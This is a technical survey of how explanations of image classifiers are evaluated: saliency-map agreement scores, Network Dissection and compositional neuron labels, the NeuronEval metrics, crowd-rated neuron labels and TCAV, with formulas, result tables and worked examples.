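### Smiles and hair colour

The second experiment used CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with labels such as "smiling" and "blond hair". Bang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise smiles on a selection in which smiling people had black hair and people who weren't smiling had blond hair, with one exception for every 100 images that fit this pattern. They trained a second ResNet-50 on a balanced selection. They used the mouth as the reference region and produced the maps with Grad-CAM.

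On test images with a similar but weaker bias, the biased classifier was right 93.6% of the time and the unbiased one 91.8%. On balanced test images, the biased classifier's accuracy fell to 66.2%. It was right on more than 99% of images with the two common combinations of hair and expression, but on only 15% and 47% of images with the two rare ones. Its map peaked on the mouth in 0% of images.

The unbiased classifier's map peaked on the mouth in only 26.3% of images, with an average IoU of 0.175. A developer who had trained only this classifier would have good reason to suspect a shortcut. Its accuracy of 91% to 95% on each combination of hair colour and expression shows that it does not depend on hair colour. But to run that test, a developer must first guess the hidden variable, and explanation alignment is meant to make such tests unnecessary.

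Bang and colleagues suggest that the unbiased classifier often used the cheeks and eyes, which also change when someone smiles. This is plausible, and their example maps include these areas, but the 26.3% could have other explanations. For images of the usual size, Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 produces only a 7 by 7 grid, so a map can miss a small mouth by one cell even if the classifier used the mouth. The classifier may also have used something irrelevant other than hair colour.

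One remedy they propose is to count the whole face as the reference region. This would make the unbiased classifier score better, but it could also raise the biased classifier's score. The biased classifier's maps often marked hair or eyebrows, and eyebrows are part of the face but also reveal hair colour.

### Three classifiers, three parts of the face

To see how much the valid evidence can vary, Bang and colleagues trained three copies of the smile classifier on the balanced images. All three reached 92% to 93% accuracy. They then compared each copy's Grad-CAM maps with hand-labelled masks for several parts of the face. The table gives the share of images in which the map peaked in each part:

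| Region | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth | 84.0% | 0.2% | 39.0% |
| Nose | 2.0% | 54.3% | 29.8% |
| Eyes | 0% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Hair | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Skin | 99.4% | 99.97% | 99.9% |

This is probably the most useful result in the study. Accuracy does not distinguish the copies, but someone who needs a smile detector for people wearing medical masks would want to know that copy A's maps almost always peak on the mouth. The differences could also help people choose classifiers to combine, so that at least one still works when part of the face is hidden.

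The same result weakens the hair-colour experiment. The mouth score ranged from 0.2% to 84.0% among classifiers with the same design and training data. The hair-colour experiment trained each classifier only once, so the gap between 26.3% and 0% could easily have been much larger or close to zero. By mouth score alone, copy B looks as biased as the classifier that had learned to use hair colour. The two experiments used different test images and drew the mouth differently, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a wide range.

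Scores vary much less between training runs when one region covers nearly all the valid evidence. Serianni and colleagues trained 20 networks at each level of bias on the pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds, and the score against the bird's outline had a standard deviation of only 0.02 to 0.03. In the heart-ultrasound study, Han and Kim trained three copies of one network and got overlaps of 0.46, 0.52 and 0.51.

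We learn little about any of the copies from the scores of about 99% for skin. The skin mask includes the mouth, nose and eyes, so a peak on any of them counts as a hit. It also fills much of a close-up portrait, so a map that always peaked near the middle would score well regardless of the classifier. With IoU, a large region tends to score low instead, because a small blob cannot cover much of it. Copy A's average IoU was 0.31 for the mouth but only 0.13 for skin, so the two versions of explanation alignment rank these regions in opposite orders. Serianni and colleagues left skin, clothing and background out of their own analysis of CelebA because these masks are so large.

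Scoring several regions side by side is therefore more informative than scoring one, provided the regions are small and do not contain one another. People must still decide which regions count as valid, and that depends on how the model will be used. Bang and colleagues give the example of reading emotions in people with facial paralysis, where a developer might want to insist that the model use the mouth.

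### 195 ImageNet classifiers

The largest experiment covered 195 published ImageNet classifiers, all from about 2022 or earlier, with between 1 million and 200 million adjustable numbers each. The reference regions were ImageNet's bounding boxes. Bang and colleagues give details for four of them, and for three other ImageNet classifiers, which fill the first three rows of this table:

| Classifier | Saliency method | Accuracy | Average IoU | Pointing game |
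|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 82% | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| RegNetX-3.2GF | Grad-CAM | 81% | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| RegNetY-1.6GF | Grad-CAM | 81% | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| CaiT-S24 | Plain gradients | 85% | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| ResNeSt-269 | Plain gradients | 85% | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| ResMLP-12 | Plain gradients | 78% | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| MobileNetV3-Small (minimal) | Plain gradients | 63% | 0.13 | 0.78 |

A less accurate model can have a higher agreement score than a more accurate one. MobileNetV3 is the least accurate of the seven models, but it scores higher than CaiT and ResNeSt under the same saliency method. This does not necessarily mean it reasons better. Bang and colleagues note that its saliency maps look less focused, and think its score is probably high because ImageNet's bounding boxes are large. They also did not subtract a chance level, so a pointing-game score near 0.5 may be little better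 than what a randomly placed peak would get.

The choice of saliency method changes the scores so much that comparisons across methods are meaningless. Comparisons across architectures are unreliable even with the same method. Transformers, which split the image into square patches, scored lower overall than convolutional networks. But their gradient maps tend to show rectangular patches, and Bang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network can't be compared directly on their scores. They hope that averaging over many images evens out errors in individual maps. Averaging should reduce random errors, but it won't remove an error that a saliency method makes on every image for one architecture.

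*Playing the network backward* (2026) found that a common implementation of the pointing game counts a hit if any of the pixels tied for the highest value lies on the object. In coarse maps, hundreds or thousands of pixels can tie. When the researchers picked one of the tied pixels at random, methods that score whole patches lost most of their advantage. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) studied networks that predict how authentic people find an image. Grad-CAM maps from different architectures correlated only moderately, and much less than maps from the same architecture. An agreement score alone does not show whether such differences come from the networks or from the saliency method.

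The IoU and pointing-game versions ranked the ImageNet classifiers similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.902. Bang and colleagues conclude that either version can be used to compare models. The choice matters more when comparing two models with similar scores than when ranking many. For example, CaiT scores higher than ResNeSt on the pointing game but lower on IoU. *CAMAL* (2026) trains networks to attend to labelled regions and compares them by average IoU, because the pointing game does not account for attention on irrelevant regions.

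If explanation alignment measured good reasoning, we might expect well-aligned classifiers to adapt better to new tasks. Bang and colleagues tested this by fitting a simple classifier to each network's last internal representation of images from CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 categories, using one example per category. The simple classifier's performance did not correlate with the network's ImageNet alignment. This is weak evidence against the measure, because CIFAR-100 pictures usually show a single object and a network that depends on backgrounds may be at little disadvantage on them.

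### Following the score as the training data changes

Serianni and colleagues used Attention-IoU to compare CelebA classifiers' maps for types of hair with their maps for "male". "Blond hair" and "wavy hair" have similar correlations with the label "male", yet the map for blond hair was closer to the map for "male" (0.72 against 0.65). They then retrained the classifiers on selections of images in which this correlation was weaker or stronger than in the original data. The score for wavy hair fell as the correlation weakened, but the score for blond hair did not change. They suggest that something unlabelled links blond hair to "male".

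The score is easier to interpret when the training data changes but the architecture and saliency method stay the same. Comparing the score with accuracy was less helpful, because Serianni and colleagues found no strong correlation across 17 CelebA attributes between a classifier's accuracy on its worst-classified group and its agreement score for the matching part of the face. The classifier for "wearing lipstick" had fairly high accuracy on that group but a low score for the mouth, and its saliency maps were almost the same as those for "male".

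Bang and colleagues had proposed building agreement into training as a next step, and others have since done so. *Saliency-R1* (2026) rewards a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in text, for the share of its saliency that falls inside a human-drawn box. The study's assumption is that faithful reasoning should produce a high share. After this training, a high score shows that the reward worked, but we need other evidence to know whether the model's answers depend on what is in the box.

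### Right for the right reasons?

Bang and colleagues describe explanation alignment as measuring "how often model decisions are made for the right reasons". The formula does not quite compute this, even if we accept every map and region as correct, because it averages over right and wrong answers alike. Suppose a classifier's accuracy is $a$ and its pointing-game average is $p$. The share of images on which it is both right and aligned can be anywhere between

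$$\max(0,\ a + p - 1) \quad \text{and} \quad \min(a,\ p)$$

RegNetY's scores for the two conditions are 0.81 and 0.89, so between 70% and 81% of images meet both. ResMLP's scores are both 0.78, so the range is 56% to 78%. The exact share can easily be found by counting the images that meet both conditions.

Whether alignment reflects reasons at all is a harder question, and it takes an experiment on the classifier to answer it. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, added noise either to the object or to the background and recorded the accuracy each time. If $a_{fg}$ is the accuracy with a noisy object, $a_{bg}$ the accuracy with a noisy background and $\bar a$ the average of the two, then their measure of how much a classifier depends on the object is

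$$RFS = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\ 1 - \bar a)}$$

A classifier that gets 60% accuracy with a noisy object and 80% with a noisy background scores 0.2/0.6 = 0.33. A classifier with equal accuracy in both cases scores 0. The denominator is the largest gap possible at the classifier's average accuracy, which makes comparisons fairer between classifiers that differ in how well they tolerate noise.

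Moayeri and colleagues found large differences between classifiers on this noise test, but the average IoU between Grad-CAM maps and object outlines was similar for most of them. ResNets trained to resist deliberately misleading images depended least on the object relative to the background, but their maps still matched the object's outline well. The noise test has its own weaknesses because noisy pictures are unusual inputs, but ranking these classifiers by IoU would have hidden a difference in behaviour that the noise test detected.

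Han and Kim made a similar comparison between two of their heart-ultrasound networks. On adults, the overlap with the left ventricle was 3.55 times chance for the first network and 4.20 times for the second, which is 18% higher. Scrambling the ventricle moved the first network's estimate twice as much as scrambling a control area did, and the second network's six times as much. Overlap ranked the networks correctly but gave little indication of how much they differed. The scrambling result also depended on the test's design. When Han and Kim scrambled only the two of 32 video frames that experts had traced, the first network's estimate moved no more than it did for the control area, presumably because the other 30 frames still showed the ventricle.

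They also checked whether overlap identifies the individual cases in which a network depends on the ventricle. They compared pairs of cases, one with strong dependence and one without, and measured how often the strongly dependent case had the higher overlap, which would be 50% by guessing. The rate was 52% for the first network and 67% for the second, so for the first network, a high overlap on a particular scan was almost no help in telling whether the ventricle had influenced the estimate.

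## Scores that match single neurons to concepts

Researchers can compare a unit's activation maps with labelled regions, much as they do with saliency maps. But a saliency map explains one decision, while a label such as "lamp" is a claim about what activates the unit in general. A good label has to account for both the images that activate the unit and those that don't, but several popular scores check only one of these.

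### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treated each unit as a rough tool for outlining a concept and looked for the concept it outlined best. They merged five collections of labelled images into a probe dataset, Broden, with almost 1,200 concepts: colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels are masks, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

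The procedure for a unit $k$ has five steps:

1. Run every Broden image $x$ through the trained classifier and record the unit's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of these activations exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the label masks, filling in the values between grid points by weighted averaging. Mark every pixel that reaches the threshold, and call the marked set $M_k(x)$.
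4. For every concept $c$, with labelled region $L_c(x)$, compute one IoU over the whole dataset:

$$IoU_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, provided that the IoU exceeds 0.04.

The formula adds up the intersections and the unions over all images before dividing, whereas explanation alignment calculates an IoU for each image and averages the results. Images without the concept can therefore lower the score. If a "lamp" unit is active in a picture with no lamp, its marked pixels enlarge the union. The sums leave out only images with no labels of the concept's type, such as close-ups of fabric in which nobody looked for objects.

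Suppose the dataset has a million pixels. The unit marks 5,000 of them, lamps cover 4,000, and 1,000 pixels are in both sets. The IoU is 1,000/8,000 = 0.125, well above the cut-off.

The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. A unit and a concept that cover equal areas reach it when only 7.7% of each area overlaps. A score of 0.04 is still 16 times the chance value for two random areas of 0.5%, so the name isn't arbitrary, but most of the unit's active area may lie on other things. Even good examples score low by the standards of saliency maps. Bau and colleagues show 30 units on their project page, with IoUs between 0.058 and 0.293, and half of them are below 0.14. Scores are low partly because the unit's active area is fixed at 0.5% of the pixels, so a concept that covers 5% of the pixels can't score above 0.1 however well the unit matches it.

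Bau and colleagues compared whole layers or networks by counting how many different concepts had at least one matching unit. Early layers matched mostly colours and textures, and late layers matched more objects and parts. Adjusting the 0.04 cut-off changed the counts but not the ranking of the networks.

"Network Dissection" also tested whether it makes sense to label single units. If a layer represented concepts equally well in every direction, random mixtures of its units would match as many concepts as the units themselves. The test replaced the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, trained to recognise scenes, with random mixtures. The mixing was a rotation, which the next layer can undo exactly, so the network's answers stayed the same. The mixtures matched 80% fewer concepts than the original units, which is good evidence that labelling single units makes sense. But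 since the count fell without any change in the network's answers, a higher count doesn't indicate a better classifier.

Crowd workers checked the labels by looking at the 15 image patches that activated each unit most strongly and deciding whether the label described most of them. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the Network Dissection labels and 91% of the descriptions written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the labels and 82% of the descriptions. These percentages cover only units for which people had already agreed on a description. Broden has too few words for simple patterns, and Network Dissection can only name a unit with a word from that dataset. It gave the label "crosswalk" to one unit that a person had described as "horizontal lines".

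### Combining concepts into formulas

A single word can't accurately describe some units. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) replaces the single concept with a logical formula that uses AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". This formula's region contains every pixel labelled "water" or "river", except the blue ones. The formula's score is the IoU between that region and the unit's top 0.5% of activations.

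There are far too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search. The search starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each one with every other concept and operator, keeps the ten best results and repeats until the formulas reach a maximum length.

"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" applied this method to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier. The average IoU was 0.059 when each unit was matched to a single concept and 0.099 when it was matched to a formula of up to ten. Network Dissection had named one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The best ten-concept formula for that unit has an IoU of 0.17. It includes pitches, courts and baseball fields as well as bullrings, and excludes football fields. The unit responds to sports grounds in general, so "bullring" was a misleading name.

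Mu and Andreas then looked through 128 units and their formulas by hand. They judged that 69% of the units responded to something coherent and that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. A coherent unit can have a formula whose concepts seem unrelated. For example, the unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" responds to vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

They also found that the classifier tended to be more accurate on images that activate units with a higher IoU, with a correlation of 0.31. For a language model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another, the correlation was −0.60. In that model, the units with the best-fitting formulas followed shallow rules, such as treating certain words as signs of a contradiction, and these rules often lead to wrong answers. A high IoU means that the concept list contains a good description of what the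 unit detects, but what it detects may still be a bad basis for a decision.

Beam search can miss the best formula because it drops candidates early. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) introduces a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU up to a given length. With Broden's labels, beam search returned a different formula from this optimal one for 9% of the units in one network, 23% in another and 39% in a third. For these units, beam search's formulas scored only slightly lower, averaging 0.073 instead of 0.077 in the first network.

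Two formulas can have the same score but different meanings. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the full search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". Their IoU is the same because no image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room. The beam-search formula suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, which cannot be tested on this dataset.

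### Why longer formulas score higher

Allowing more concepts can't lower the best IoU, because a search can always keep the shorter formula. In practice the score nearly always rises, and a little algebra explains why. Let $I$ be the size of the intersection for the current formula and $U$ the size of the union. Suppose that adding "OR $c$" brings in new pixels, $u$ of them inside the unit's active area and $v$ outside it. The $u$ pixels were already part of the union, so only the $v$ pixels enlarge it:

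$$\frac{I+u}{U+v} > \frac{I}{U} \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \frac{u}{v} > \frac{I}{U}$$

At an IoU of 0.059, the average for single concepts, adding a concept to the formula raises the score if the unit is active on more than about one in 18 of the pixels that concept adds. With over a thousand concepts to choose from, one will almost always meet this threshold. La Rosa and Gilpin note that with no limit on formula length, the highest possible IoU would approach 1.

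### Detection accuracy

Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, objected to using IoU both to search for formulas and to judge the results. They proposed a different score for the judging:

$$DetAcc = \frac{\text{images in which the unit's active area overlaps the label's region}}{\text{images that contain the label's region}}$$

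If 200 images contain a lamp and the unit is active on some part of the lamp in 150 of them, the detection accuracy of "lamp" is 0.75, even if the active area covers only a small part of each lamp. Under this measure, adding a concept with OR helps only if the unit responds to that concept consistently.

One study compared single concepts with three-concept formulas in four scene classifiers. The formula had the higher IoU for at least 99.8% of units in every classifier, but the higher detection accuracy for only 43% to 61%. The study then used detection accuracy to decide when beam search should stop adding concepts, and 245 of the 512 units in one network kept a single-concept label. Using detection accuracy to choose among the candidate formulas worked less well. It gave 438 of the 512 units a single concept, and the scores then correlated less strongly with the classifier's accuracy.

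Detection accuracy uses only images that contain the concept, so a unit that is active on lamps, beds and chairs can score as well for "lamp" as a unit active only on lamps. It also favours large concepts, because any overlap counts.

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) therefore recommends reporting several scores together. One is activation coverage, the share of the unit's active area that falls inside the label's region, which would be low for the unit that also responds to beds and chairs. Confusingly, the paper's formula for "detection accuracy" counts pixels, and it calls the score that counts images "samples coverage".

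### NeuronEval

These scores look unrelated, but Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that they have the same three ingredients. Their framework, NeuronEval, consists of:

- an activation vector $a$, which lists the unit's activation on each of the $n$ items in the probe dataset
- a concept vector $c$, which lists whether each item shows the concept, as 0 or 1 or as a probability
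- a metric, which turns the two vectors into one number

An item can be a whole image or a single pixel. The entries of $c$ can come from existing labels, crowd workers or another model. Network Dissection uses pixels as items, existing labels for $c$ and IoU as the metric. Oikarinen and colleagues put the evaluations from 19 studies of image and language models into this form and compared 18 metrics. All 18 measure how well a label describes what activates a unit, not how the unit affects the network's output.

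Let $A$ be the set of items on which the unit is active, after applying a threshold, and $C$ the set of items that show the concept. Three of the metrics are simple ratios:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|} \qquad IoU = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

NeuronEval treats the concept as a prediction of when the unit will be active, so recall is the share of active items that show the concept. For a saliency map, the corresponding measure is precision, the share of the marked area that lies on the object. Papers that treat the unit as a detector of the concept also use precision and recall the other way round from NeuronEval. In NeuronEval's terms, detection accuracy is a kind of precision and activation coverage is recall.

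Correlation needs no threshold, because it uses the activations themselves. With $\mu$ for a vector's mean and $\sigma$ for its standard deviation,

$$\text{correlation} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a \sigma_c}$$

AUC pairs every active item with every inactive one. It is the share of pairs in which the active item has the higher concept value, with ties counting half:

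$$AUC = \frac{1}{|A|\,(n-|A|)} \sum_{i \in A} \sum_{j \notin A} \left( \mathbb{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[c_i = c_j] \right)$$

The mean activation difference (MAD) is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it:

$$MAD = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} a_i - \frac{1}{n-|C|}\sum_{i \notin C} a_i$$

### A unit for pets

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the metrics with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit's activation is 1 on the dogs and the cat and 0 on the rest, so the right label is "pet". They calculated recall, precision and IoU for four labels, and the other columns follow from the formulas.

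| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | AUC | Correlation | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | – |

Recall is perfect for "animal" as well as "pet", so it can't expose a label that is too broad. Precision is perfect for "dog" and "cat" as well as "pet", so it can't expose a label that is too narrow. The other four metrics single out "pet". (Correlation and MAD have no value for "animal", because every picture shows one and there is nothing to compare them with.)

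Labels are often too narrow or too broad. For example, "cat" is too narrow for a unit that responds to both cats and cars, and "bird" is too broad for one that responds only to birds in flight.

### Deleting and adding labels

If a concept describes a unit well, narrowing or broadening the concept should lower its score. Oikarinen and colleagues built two tests on this idea. In the missing labels test, they deleted each of the concept's positive labels with probability one half. In the extra labels test, they marked random items as positive until the concept had about twice as many positive labels.

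A metric passes if its score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, falls by more than 0.001 for more than 90% of units in both tests. The tests used real units from image and language models, and simulated units that match a concept perfectly. The table gives the results for real units.

| Metric | Score falls after deleting labels | Score falls after adding labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | No |
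| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |

Of the 18 metrics, only the five at the bottom of the table pass. Two others are borderline because they fail only under some conditions.

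F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, equals $2\,IoU/(1+IoU)$, so it always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. Cosine similarity is $\sum_i a_i c_i$ divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths, and correlation is the cosine similarity after subtracting each vector's mean. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, which we get by varying the minimum concept value at which we count the concept as present in an item.

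The failures of precision and recall follow from their formulas. Deleting labels at random shrinks the numerator and denominator of precision together, so precision doesn't change on average. Adding labels can't lower recall, because every active item that had the concept label keeps it.

### Why rare concepts defeat accuracy and AUC

Accuracy is the share of items on which the unit and the label are both "on" or both "off". Accuracy and AUC are unreliable when the concept is rare.

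If 10 of 10,000 images show the concept and a unit is active on exactly those 10, every metric in the next table starts at 1.

| Metric | After deleting 5 of the 10 labels | After adding 10 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| MAD | 0.9995 | 0.5 |
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |

After the additions, half of the concept's labels are wrong, yet accuracy falls by only 0.001 because the unit and the label still agree on 9,980 inactive images. AUC also barely changes, because it compares the 10 active images with 9,990 inactive ones, and only 10 of those inactive images have gained a label. MAD has the same problem after deletions, because the five active images that lost their label have little effect on an average over 9,995 images. IoU leaves out the images where the unit and the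 label are both "off", so agreement on those images can't hide the errors.

The problem goes away when the concept is common. If the unit and the concept both cover 2,000 of the 10,000 images, doubling the labels lowers accuracy to 0.8 and AUC to 0.875. In the simulations, every metric except recall detected the extra labels when units were active on more than 10% of inputs. But a single ImageNet category makes up only 0.1% of that dataset's validation images, the same share as the 10 images in the example.

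A biased sample can make even a good metric unreliable. To save money, some studies compute correlation on a sample made up of half the unit's top activations and half random items. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this with 25 items of each kind. In the extra labels test, correlation fell for only 60% of real units, compared with 99.9% on the full data. Top activations are so over-represented in the sample that correlation behaves much like recall.

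Studies that generate their own test images create them from the text of a neuron's label and count every other image as lacking the concept, although some of those images show it too. The image labels are therefore incomplete. Such studies often use MAD, which hardly changes when image labels are missing, but for the same reason it can't show that a neuron's label is too narrow.

Passing the two tests is a minimum requirement, since they check whether a score falls but not how far. Random additions may not resemble the errors in real labels, but the results were almost identical when Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra labels test with real broader categories instead.

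### Units whose function we know

We know the correct label in advance for some units, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, which each give the score for one category. Oikarinen and colleagues used each metric to score every pairing of such a unit with a candidate label, then measured how consistently the metric ranked correct pairs above incorrect ones. A result of 1 means that every correct pair scored higher than every incorrect pair, and guessing gives roughly 0.

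| Metric | Average result |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.81 |
| Precision | 0.80 |
| AUC | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 0.72 |
| MAD | 0.70 |
| Recall | 0.67 |
| Correlation on top and random items | 0.66 |

Correlation probably beats IoU because it keeps the graded activations, while IoU needs a threshold and no single threshold suits every unit. Precision comes very close to IoU even though it fails the missing labels test. This may be because most of the wrong candidates were unrelated to the right label, and precision is weak mainly at rejecting labels that are too narrow. The comparison also favours clear-cut cases, since last-layer units are trained to match their categories, while units in the middle of the network are not trained to match any word.

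Cosine similarity did almost as well as correlation, but it depends on the unit's average activation. The unit in the earlier example, which has an activation of 1 on the 10 images with the concept and 0 on the other 9,990, has a cosine similarity of 1 with the concept. Adding 1 to every activation doesn't change how well the unit separates the images, and the correlation is still 1, but the cosine similarity falls to 0.06. A useless label that applies to all 10,000 images would then score 0.9995. Correlation avoids this because it subtracts the mean.

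### Ratings of the top images

Perhaps the most common way to evaluate a unit's label is to show people the images that activate the unit most and ask whether the label fits. This measures recall, the share of the top images that show the concept, or $|A \cap C|/|A|$. Raters don't see the images outside $A$, so they can't tell whether many of those images also show the concept. For the pets unit, they would see two dogs and a cat, and could correctly say that "animal" fits all three.

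The crowd workers who checked the Network Dissection labels also saw only top patches. Their 71% approval is evidence that the labels fit strong activations, but some of the approved labels may be too broad. IoU, the score used to choose the labels, penalises such labels, so it was a stricter test than the human check in this respect.

Correlation over the whole dataset would fix this, but someone would have to label every image for every candidate concept. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimate that evaluating one label of one unit on 50,000 images would cost about $600. They made it affordable by choosing the images more cleverly and combining the ratings more carefully.

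A random sample doesn't work because most concepts are rare. If a concept appears in 0.1% of images, 180 random images will contain no example of it about five times out of six. The study therefore uses importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and then gives them less weight. The ideal is to pick an image $x_i$ in proportion to its contribution to the correlation:

$$q^*(x_i) \propto |\bar a_i \bar c_i|$$

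The bars mean that each vector has been shifted to a mean of 0 and scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The concept values are unknown until raters provide them, so the method first estimates them with SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. A fifth of the sampling probability stays uniform in case the estimates are wrong. If the method picks an image 20 times as often as uniform sampling would, the image counts for a twentieth as much. Sampling this way reduces the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

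Rater errors are especially harmful for rare concepts. In a trial with known answers, raters were wrong about 23% of the time. Oikarinen and colleagues had estimated 13% in an earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), based on five units with unambiguous concepts. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images show the concept and a single rater has a 23% error rate. The rater would correctly mark 77 of the 100 images and wrongly mark 2,277 of the other 9,900.

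The study's remedy is to use Bayes' rule, which combines the ratings with a prior, the probability that the concept is present before anyone has looked. Assume an error rate of 23% and a prior of 5%. If two of three raters say yes, a majority vote would record the concept as present, but its actual probability is

$$\frac{0.77^2 \times 0.23 \times 0.05}{0.77^2 \times 0.23 \times 0.05 + 0.23^2 \times 0.77 \times 0.95} \approx 0.15$$

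If all three say yes, it is 0.66. The prior can be the same for every image, or SigLIP can supply one for each image. Combining ratings this way reduces the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about three.

### What the large crowd study found

The main study covered five labelling methods and 100 units in each of two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Three raters judged 180 images for each of the 1,000 pairs of a unit and a label. This cost $2,160, about a fortieth of what random sampling and majority votes would have cost for similar accuracy.

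Network Dissection missed the final five after a preliminary round that used SigLIP in place of human raters. Its labels had an average correlation of 0.124 with the ResNet's units and 0.034 with the transformer's. The best method, Linear Explanations, reached 0.241 and 0.297, even though it was limited to one concept per unit and normally uses a weighted sum, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. The comparison put Network Dissection at a disadvantage because, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out, Broden probably lacks many of the animal species that ImageNet classifiers distinguish, and the transformer's units gave one number per image instead of the map that Network Dissection needs.

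Linear Explanations also came first with human raters. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this to the method being the only one in the study that fits the whole range of a unit's activations. Two methods based on large language models did no better than simpler ones. The two describe only the strongest activations, which tends to make their labels too specific, and their labels vary more in quality from unit to unit.

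The size of the lead is less certain, because the winning version of Linear Explanations also uses SigLIP to find its labels. With SigLIP's priors, that version's average correlation on the transformer was 0.245, against the runner-up's 0.157. With the same prior for every image, the averages were 0.102 and 0.093, a difference well within the margin of error.

The best methods had average correlations of only about 0.2, which means that whether an image shows the concept accounts for about 4% of the variation in the unit's activation. Rater errors lower these figures somewhat, and some units had much higher correlations. One unit in the transformer, which seems to respond only to ibex and mountain goats, had a correlation above 0.5. But for a typical unit in these two layers, the best one-concept label from any of the five methods leaves most of the variation in its activation unexplained.

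## Scores for concept directions and concept-based classifiers

Even if no single unit detects a concept well, a combination of units might. A concept activation vector (CAV) assigns a weight to each activation in a layer so that the weighted sum is high for images with the concept and low for images without it. A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first predicts the concepts in an image, then uses those predictions to choose a category. Researchers usually judge both by how accurately they detect the concept, but either can score well by detecting something else that often appears with it.

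### Training a concept activation vector

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced CAVs so that people could ask a trained network about any concept they can illustrate with pictures. Finding the vector for "striped" takes four steps:

1. Collect images with stripes and random images without them. For some concepts, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.
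2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier, often called a probe, to separate the two sets. It computes $v \cdot z + b$ from the activations $z$ and answers "striped" if the result is positive.
4. Scale $v$ to length 1. This is the CAV.

The next question is whether the network's score for "zebra" would rise if the activations moved slightly in this direction. Let $f_l(x)$ be the activations of image $x$ in layer $l$, and $h_k$ the rest of the network, which turns them into the score for class $k$. The sensitivity is the directional derivative

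$$S_{k}(x) = \nabla h_k(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity:

$$TCAV_k = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_k(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Suppose a layer has only two activations and the vector for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8). For four zebra pictures, the gradients of the zebra score are (2, −1), (1, 1), (0.5, 0) and (−1, 0.5). The sensitivities are 0.4, 1.4, 0.3 and −0.2. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. If the last sensitivity were −20, the score would still be 0.75, because the score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities.

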